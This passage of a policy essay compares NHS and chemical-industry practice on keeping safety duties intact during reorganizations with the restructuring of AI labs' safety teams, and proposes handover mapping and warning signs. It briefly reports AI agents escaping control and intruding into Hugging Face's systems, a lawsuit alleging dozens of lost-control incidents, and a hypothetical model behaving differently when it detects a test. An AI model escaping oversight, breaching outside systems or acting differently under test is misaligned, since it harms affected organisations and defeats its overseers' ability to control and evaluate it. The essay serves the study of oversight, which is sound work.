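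OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* presents her as the latest in a string of departing safety leaders. However, Axios reported that the company's second-in-command, its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer had also left within about a month. The second-in-command left for health reasons. These other departures make the loss of several safety leaders weaker evidence of a problem specific to safety. One of Axios's sources called the departures a long-overdue clear-out of underperforming leaders, but that explanation suits the company.

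The few retention figures are dated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described people "individually giving up", which is the closest thing on record to evidence of demoralization. But he was a critic who had already left the company when he gave these figures, and some of the drop may be due to transfers rather than resignations.

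SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% of OpenAI's. Those figures cover all employees, and differences in pay or job offers from rivals could explain the gap.

### Why resignations are a poor guide to morale

Researchers who publicly explain why they resigned are not typical of everyone who resigns, let alone of those who stay. A researcher who leaves in anger is more likely to speak out, and to find reporters who want to listen, than one who leaves for a better salary. Departing staff can also face pressure to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked them to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

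Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff and ten resign in a year. Four say publicly that they have lost faith in the company. The other six give no reason, and the 90 who remain say nothing. The share of the 100 who have lost faith could be anything from 4% to 100%.

A survey narrows the range a great deal, even if many people ignore it. In autumn 2025, 66% of NHS England's staff answered its survey, and 43% of those felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. If none of the people who didn't reply felt safe, the true share would be

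0.66 × 43% ≈ 28%.

If all of them felt safe, the total would be 28% + 34% = 62%. The range is wide, but at least 38% of staff did not feel safe. NHS England published these results while ministers were preparing to abolish it. No leading AI lab publishes equivalent results, so the public can't tell whether the typical safety researcher is weary or content.

Some lab staff do speak up. In the summer of 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed an open letter urging governments to support work on ways to pace the development of automated AI. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that OpenAI's corporate account shared the letter with apparent approval. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control.

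This is evidence against general silence, but chief scientists risk little by signing a letter their employers like. A junior tester who thinks next week's launch is unsafe has to tell a manager who wants it to go ahead. As at NHS England, people can speak openly about one subject and be guarded about another. The evidence that oversight staff at AI labs have lost heart is weak, and the evidence that reorganization is the cause is weaker.

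### How far the comparison with health systems goes

Of the ways reorganization can harm safety in the NHS, the loss of knowledge when specialists leave probably applies best to AI labs. A researcher's private suspicion about a model can get lost in a handover as easily as a health official's worry about a hospital. The effects on staff probably differ more between the NHS and AI labs.

England's integrated care boards are cutting about a third of their staff, while AI labs have been growing. Nobody seems to have lost a job in the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, as Constantin noted. Researchers whose skills every lab wants also face less of the uncertainty that accompanied change fatigue at the European bank. But sickness absence rose after Norwegian hospital mergers that involved no layoffs, so job security may not fully prevent the harm.

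Safety researchers can also leave more easily than NHS managers, whose skills suit one very large employer. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor at OpenAI, went to a start-up founded by the company's former chief technology officer. Tired NHS managers may stay for years and stop objecting, but a safety researcher in the same state may join a competitor within a month, and the lab loses her knowledge all at once. If reorganization does demoralize lab staff, I expect the effect to appear more in turnover than in sick leave or survey scores.

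Ministers usually need Parliament to approve a major reorganization, which can take years but gives opponents a chance to stop it. Opposition in the House of Lords, for example, saved HSSIB from a merger. OpenAI's executives moved its safety teams in July with a memo. This approach spares staff a long wait, but gives them little time to write handover notes and gives outsiders no chance to object.

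Reorganizations also come faster at OpenAI. Between May 2024 and August 2026 the company closed three safety teams (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment), twice divided Preparedness's work among several leaders, and reportedly changed whom its safety teams answer to twice. The six gaps between these seven changes averaged about four and a half months. If each change delayed other work by 18 months, as the London mergers did, OpenAI's safety staff would never have had an undisrupted week. That is hard to believe of people who tested so many models in the period, so a new reporting line must usually cost far less time than a hospital merger. With a delay of one month, the share of time disrupted would be

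1/4.5 ≈ 22%,

and with a delay of three months it would be 67%. Nobody has measured the true figure, and it would be lower for any one team, since most of the changes affected only some of them.

Even a short disruption could matter at an AI lab, because AI incidents develop faster than failures in hospital care. Poor care at Stafford continued for years, so an authority that lost six months to a merger could still have stepped in and spared many patients. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. A safety team distracted for a week could have missed the whole attack.

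AI labs also face fewer outside checks. The Francis inquiry could compel witnesses to testify and demand documents. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for six days, at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It was satisfied that the report disclosed any important removals by OpenAI. It also acknowledged that it drafted and edited with the risk in mind that labs might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents.

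Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators but thought the terms of the investigation were far too restrictive. One wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its first visit proved too short, but it could have refused.

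Outsiders learned some of what they now know from other companies and the courts. According to the California public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of those incidents publicly.

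## How to reorganize without losing safety functions

Outsiders tend to learn about safety problems at AI labs from incidents, leaks or lawsuits. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors don't want to wait for an accident, so they expect operators to check in advance whether a reorganization could weaken safety. Operators do this through management of change, a procedure for assessing a change's safety effects beforehand and monitoring them afterwards. They routinely use it when altering pipes or valves, but less often when changing who reports to whom.

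### The method for dangerous sites

In 2003, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, issued advice on reorganizations titled *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. It describes a 1992 fire at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, that killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel containing unstable sludge. Because of a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had organized the cleaning, and the area manager they reported to was overworked.

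HSE wants employers to begin by listing who does what for safety. The list should include duties outside people's everyday jobs, such as emergency roles, and habits that nobody has written down. Managers seldom know all of these, so they have to ask the staff and contractors who do the work.

The employer then maps each duty from its old owner to a new one and checks that the new owner has the skill and the time. Adding up each person's hours matters because one manager can end up with five new duties through transfers that each looked reasonable. For large changes, HSE also suggests working through possible emergencies to see whether the new team could cope.

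HSE separates the risks of the new structure from the risks of moving to it. A safer structure can still be dangerous to introduce, because people have to train, write new procedures and cover for one another while doing their normal work. Workload therefore usually rises during the transition, even when the plan is to cut staff.

Before the change takes effect, managers should set conditions for going ahead, and they should not cut staff until those conditions are met. They should also start measuring early signs of trouble by then, such as overtime and maintenance backlogs, to give them a baseline for later figures. HSE recommends a review six months to a year afterwards, and says employers must be willing to reverse the change if it proves dangerous. Independent experts should challenge the plan, since managers who are enthusiastic or under pressure find it hard to be objective.

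Nuclear operators' licences require them to control any reorganization that could affect safety, and to get the regulator's agreement before making the most significant changes. For most other employers, the detailed steps are only advice, although the law still requires them to control the risks.

The method's effectiveness is uncertain because HSE based it on accident investigations and experience, and did not compare sites that used it with sites that didn't. HSE admitted in 2003 that there were no robust, generally accepted ways to keep reorganizations safe. Its *Why is organisational change an issue?* says that employers still usually control organizational changes less thoroughly than changes to equipment. The Hickson & Welch fire shows why somebody should check a reorganization, but it can't show that a check would have prevented the fire.

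### Handover documents in the NHS

The NHS adopted part of this approach before it abolished the primary care trusts and strategic health authorities in 2013. It had long used formal handovers for money and buildings, but not for the quality of care. The National Quality Board's *Maintaining and improving quality during the transition* (2011) required each outgoing body to write a "legacy document" for its successors.

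Some of the people responsible had been involved in the poor 2006 handover in the West Midlands. David Nicholson, who had run the three old authorities during that merger, chaired the board. Cynthia Bower, who had taken over the merged authority without a formal handover, was one of the Care Quality Commission's representatives on the group that prepared the plan.

Legacy documents had to cover current performance, unresolved risks and relevant history, such as a hospital trust having changed its leaders five times in five years. Groups of primary care trusts had to finish theirs by 30 June 2011, and the strategic authorities by 31 October. Each body had to discuss its document at board level, preferably in public, and regulators were to see it so they could point out omissions. Departing chief executives also had to brief their successors in person, and the successors were responsible for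 making sure they understood the problems they were inheriting.

The board found little research on how large reorganizations affect care, so it borrowed ideas from handovers between hospital shifts and in other high-risk work. These included having the incoming team repeat information back and delaying the transfer if anyone doubted that the situation was stable.

A national team reviewed the first handovers, in which the old bodies passed responsibilities to larger clusters. The National Quality Board's *How to* (2012), a guide for the final handover in 2013, reports the team's findings. Conversations were the most useful part of the first handovers. Too much written information was as unhelpful as too little, and links to other documents stopped working when an old body's website closed. Information on hospitals was generally good, but information on services such as general practice,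 ambulances and mental health needed improvement. Discussing the handover documents in public helped people take them seriously.

The bodies did produce handover documents, whereas Shropshire and Staffordshire's performance staff did not in 2006. But the check consisted of four one-day visits, and one of its two leaders, Ian Cumming, had led the work on the original plan. It examined how the handovers had gone, but not whether the new bodies acted on individual warnings. Moving duties into a cluster was probably also easier than abolishing the organizations.

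The 2012 guide added two safeguards well suited to the failures at Stafford. Each body had to list all its functions and flag any whose new owner was "unknown". Staff also had to pass on hunches they couldn't prove. To avoid libel and protect confidentiality, they were to do this in conversation, with notes recording who attended and which topics they discussed. This was sensible, but the hunch itself was kept only in the memories of the people present, who might leave in the next reorganization.

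### Impact assessments before a decision

The Francis inquiry recommended in 2013 that, before accepting any major structural change to the health system, ministers publish assessments of its impact and risks and allow a public debate. It listed eight questions to answer, including whether a smaller change within the existing structure would be enough, how to preserve people's knowledge, and how to keep necessary work going during the transition. It also asked how the new system could adapt to experience so that it would not need another restructuring.

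The UK Government accepted the recommendation and agreed that a comprehensive evaluation should follow each change. In its later progress report, it wrote only, "No further update is required".

Ministers did not follow the recommendation when they decided to abolish NHS England. Eight months after the announcement, the Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had failed to conduct impact assessments (Markson, 2025, *'Replicating poor practices': MPs raise concerns over health reforms*). In a written answer to Parliament, Smyth (2025, *NHS England*) promised an assessment alongside the legislation. The assessment came out on 14 May 2026, 14 months after the announcement and six months after ministers had approved redundancies at the integrated care boards. Parliament could still use it when debating the Bill, but the changes it assessed were already well under way.

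According to the health department's summary, most of the published assessments compared only the ministers' preferred option with carrying on as before. That gives a weak answer to Francis's question about smaller changes. The law firm Burges Salmon noted that the assessment of NHS England's abolition expected most transfers of functions to have a "neutral impact" on patients, because someone else would carry out the same functions. In Kent, infection monitoring was also supposed to continue after responsibility for it moved, but nobody did it properly.

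The department admitted that so many changes at once created short-term risks for integrated care boards, and it responded with guidance and support. It also intends to evaluate the reforms if the Bill becomes law, which would be an improvement on most earlier reorganizations.

An earlier assessment might not have changed the decision, since officials can write one to justify what ministers already want. But somebody would have had to ask what would happen to the boards' work on special educational needs before some boards made the staff who did it redundant. Completing the 2012 template would have shown that this work had no confirmed new owner, and following HSE's advice would have meant keeping the staff in place until it had one.

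### The 2025 lessons

Dayan and colleagues drew on past reorganizations and two private discussions with officials and experts in July 2025. They concluded that abolishing NHS England would go well only if the government had a clear vision and explained it openly and sensitively to staff at every level. The merged organization also needed to start building a common culture early. They advised moving quickly enough to limit cost and uncertainty, but not so quickly that there was no time to get the basics right.

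The government has only partly followed this advice. By March 2026 it had what Hoddinott called a more coherent process for designing the new department, though a senior civil servant had described the reorganization as "utter chaos". It still lacked an agreed vision in September. The Institute for Government also warned that NHS England staff, who are paid much more than the department's civil servants, might leave rather than join a department with a very different culture.

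It is too early to know whether the advice works, and it rests more on expert judgement than on measurement. Officials have had few other sources of advice. The Institute for Government's *Why abolishing public bodies often goes wrong* points out that the government had abolished hundreds of public bodies in a decade while giving little guidance on how to do it.

### A merger two weeks before a release

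Suppose an AI lab plans to move its evaluation team, which tests models for dangers, into its research department on 1 June and release a model on 15 June. Before the move, a manager lists the team's six safety duties.

| Safety duty | Old owner | New owner | Open review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test whether models could help with a biological attack | Biology lead | Biology lead, now in research | Final test of the release version | 10 June |
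| Test how well models can hack | Cybersecurity lead | Cybersecurity lead, now in research | Retest after a late change in training | 10 June |
| Keep models isolated during tests | Evaluation engineer | Research computing group | Repair of a known weakness | 4 June |
| Deal with outside testers' findings | Evaluation programme manager | Research programme manager | Replies to two reports | 11 June |
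| Follow up odd behaviour seen in training | Deputy head of evaluation | Nobody | A model that behaved differently when it seemed to detect a test | None |
| Recommend whether to release a model | Head of evaluation | Vice president of research | Recommendation on the new model | 12 June |

The deputy head followed up odd behaviour because she was good at it, although it wasn't in her job description. The merger abolishes her post, and she moves to another department. The evaluation staff assume that the researchers will take over the follow-up because they run the training, while the researchers assume that the evaluation staff brought the duty with them. The follow-up never had a deadline, so it doesn't show up as overdue when it stops.

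Mapping catches the gap only if the manager lists the work people do instead of their posts. A list drawn from job descriptions would leave out the deputy's work but still look complete, because every duty on it would have a new owner. Before the deputy moves, the manager has to ask her what she does and what still worries her. The lab can then require, as a condition of the merger, that every duty have a named owner who has spoken to the previous one. It can also refuse to release the model until the new owner has looked into the odd behaviour.

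Mapping would not reveal the problem with the release recommendation, because that duty has a new owner. The new owner is the vice president of research, who wants the model out on time. Somebody assessing the new structure should notice this conflict of interest and could let the head of evaluation keep the duty and report to the board.

Assessing the transition raises a third problem, the timing. Say that the people responsible for the open reviews have 40 working days between them before the release, and that the reviews need 35. A merger also takes up time. Senior staff at Public Health England spent 20% of theirs managing that body's abolition, according to one interviewee cited by the King's Fund. At the same rate, the merger would take 8 of the lab's 40 days:

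35 + 8 = 43.

The reviews would be three days short even if nothing went wrong. If the research computing group needed a week to understand the weakness it had inherited, the cybersecurity lead would have to delay her retest or run it on a system that models could escape from. Without the merger, the lab would have five days to spare. The obvious solution is to merge the teams after the release. If the executives insist on merging them on 1 June, they should postpone the release.

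### Warning signs for boards and regulators

A lab's directors would not see most of this on an organization chart. I propose the following signs that they, a health body's board, or a regulator could track. Nobody has tested the signs as a set, and the thresholds are guesses.

| Proposed warning sign | What to count | When to ask questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unowned duties | Safety duties without a named person who has accepted them | One or more |
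| Overdue reviews | Safety reviews past their deadline, with deliberate pauses listed separately | More than before the reorganization |
| Rushed reviews | The time reviewers had, as a share of the time they asked for | Below 75% |
| Vacancies | Oversight posts that are empty or have a temporary holder | A senior post empty for a month, or more vacancies than before |
| Neglected concerns | Concerns from before the reorganization with no recorded action since | Any older than three months |
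| Frequent reorganization | Months since the same team's last reorganization | Fewer than 18 |

Several of these signs would have appeared in cases described earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness team went about ten months without a head. At Stafford, managers disagreed about who should supervise hospitals, so they could not all have accepted the same list of duties. But it is easy to design warning signs that fit known failures. Measuring how often these signs raise false alarms would require a record of many reorganizations, including successful ones.

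The figures also need a starting point, since posts may have been empty long before the reorganization, as many were in England's hospital-building programme.

Managers could make the figures look good without making anyone safer, for example by putting one busy executive's name beside every duty. To check, a director or inspector could phone a few of the named owners and ask which problems they have inherited, since someone who doesn't know is not really the owner.

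### What the procedure costs

Checking a reorganization delays it, which can cause harm when the existing structure is dangerous. If the estimate of 69 fewer deaths a year from Greater Manchester's second stroke reform is right, each month of delay would have meant nearly six more deaths. Delay also prolongs uncertainty for staff, which HSE advises employers to keep as short as possible.

HSE advises matching the effort to the danger. A change to a small team's reporting line might need an afternoon, and the invented lab could fill in its table in a day or two. A plan to abolish the body that runs the NHS should take months. An urgent correction can go ahead with a short list of essential duties, as long as somebody completes the mapping soon afterwards. I think a brief delay is usually worth it when the change affects oversight staff, because their mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer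 than a late project would.

A bigger worry is that the procedure will produce little except paperwork. The health bodies in Kent had a signed agreement about who would monitor infections and still understood it differently. The Care Quality Commission's new regional director got a briefing about Morecambe Bay, but it was wrong. Filling in templates also takes up the time of the people whose knowledge is most at risk of being lost, often while they are looking for new jobs. In 2011, the NHS found conversations more useful than documents, so an organization short of time should arrange conversations first and keep the documents short.

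No procedure removes the fatigue of repeated change. Van Doninck (2024), in *Avoiding repetitive change injury in the public sector*, measured the stress hormone cortisol in hair samples from local government staff and found that uncertainty during change was a key source of chronic stress. Clear, task-focused leadership and a strong attachment to the organization may have protected some people. Management of change could help a little by telling staff sooner who will do what. But good communication only slightly weakened the link between reorganizations and fatigue at the European bank, and more mapping and meetings would add to the demands on staff who are already tired.

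The procedure also doesn't lengthen the time between reorganizations, which largely determines how long staff have to recover. HSE warns employers against making too many changes at once, and boards and ministers should be just as wary of making changes in quick succession. They should leave a recently reorganized safety team alone unless its new structure is dangerous.
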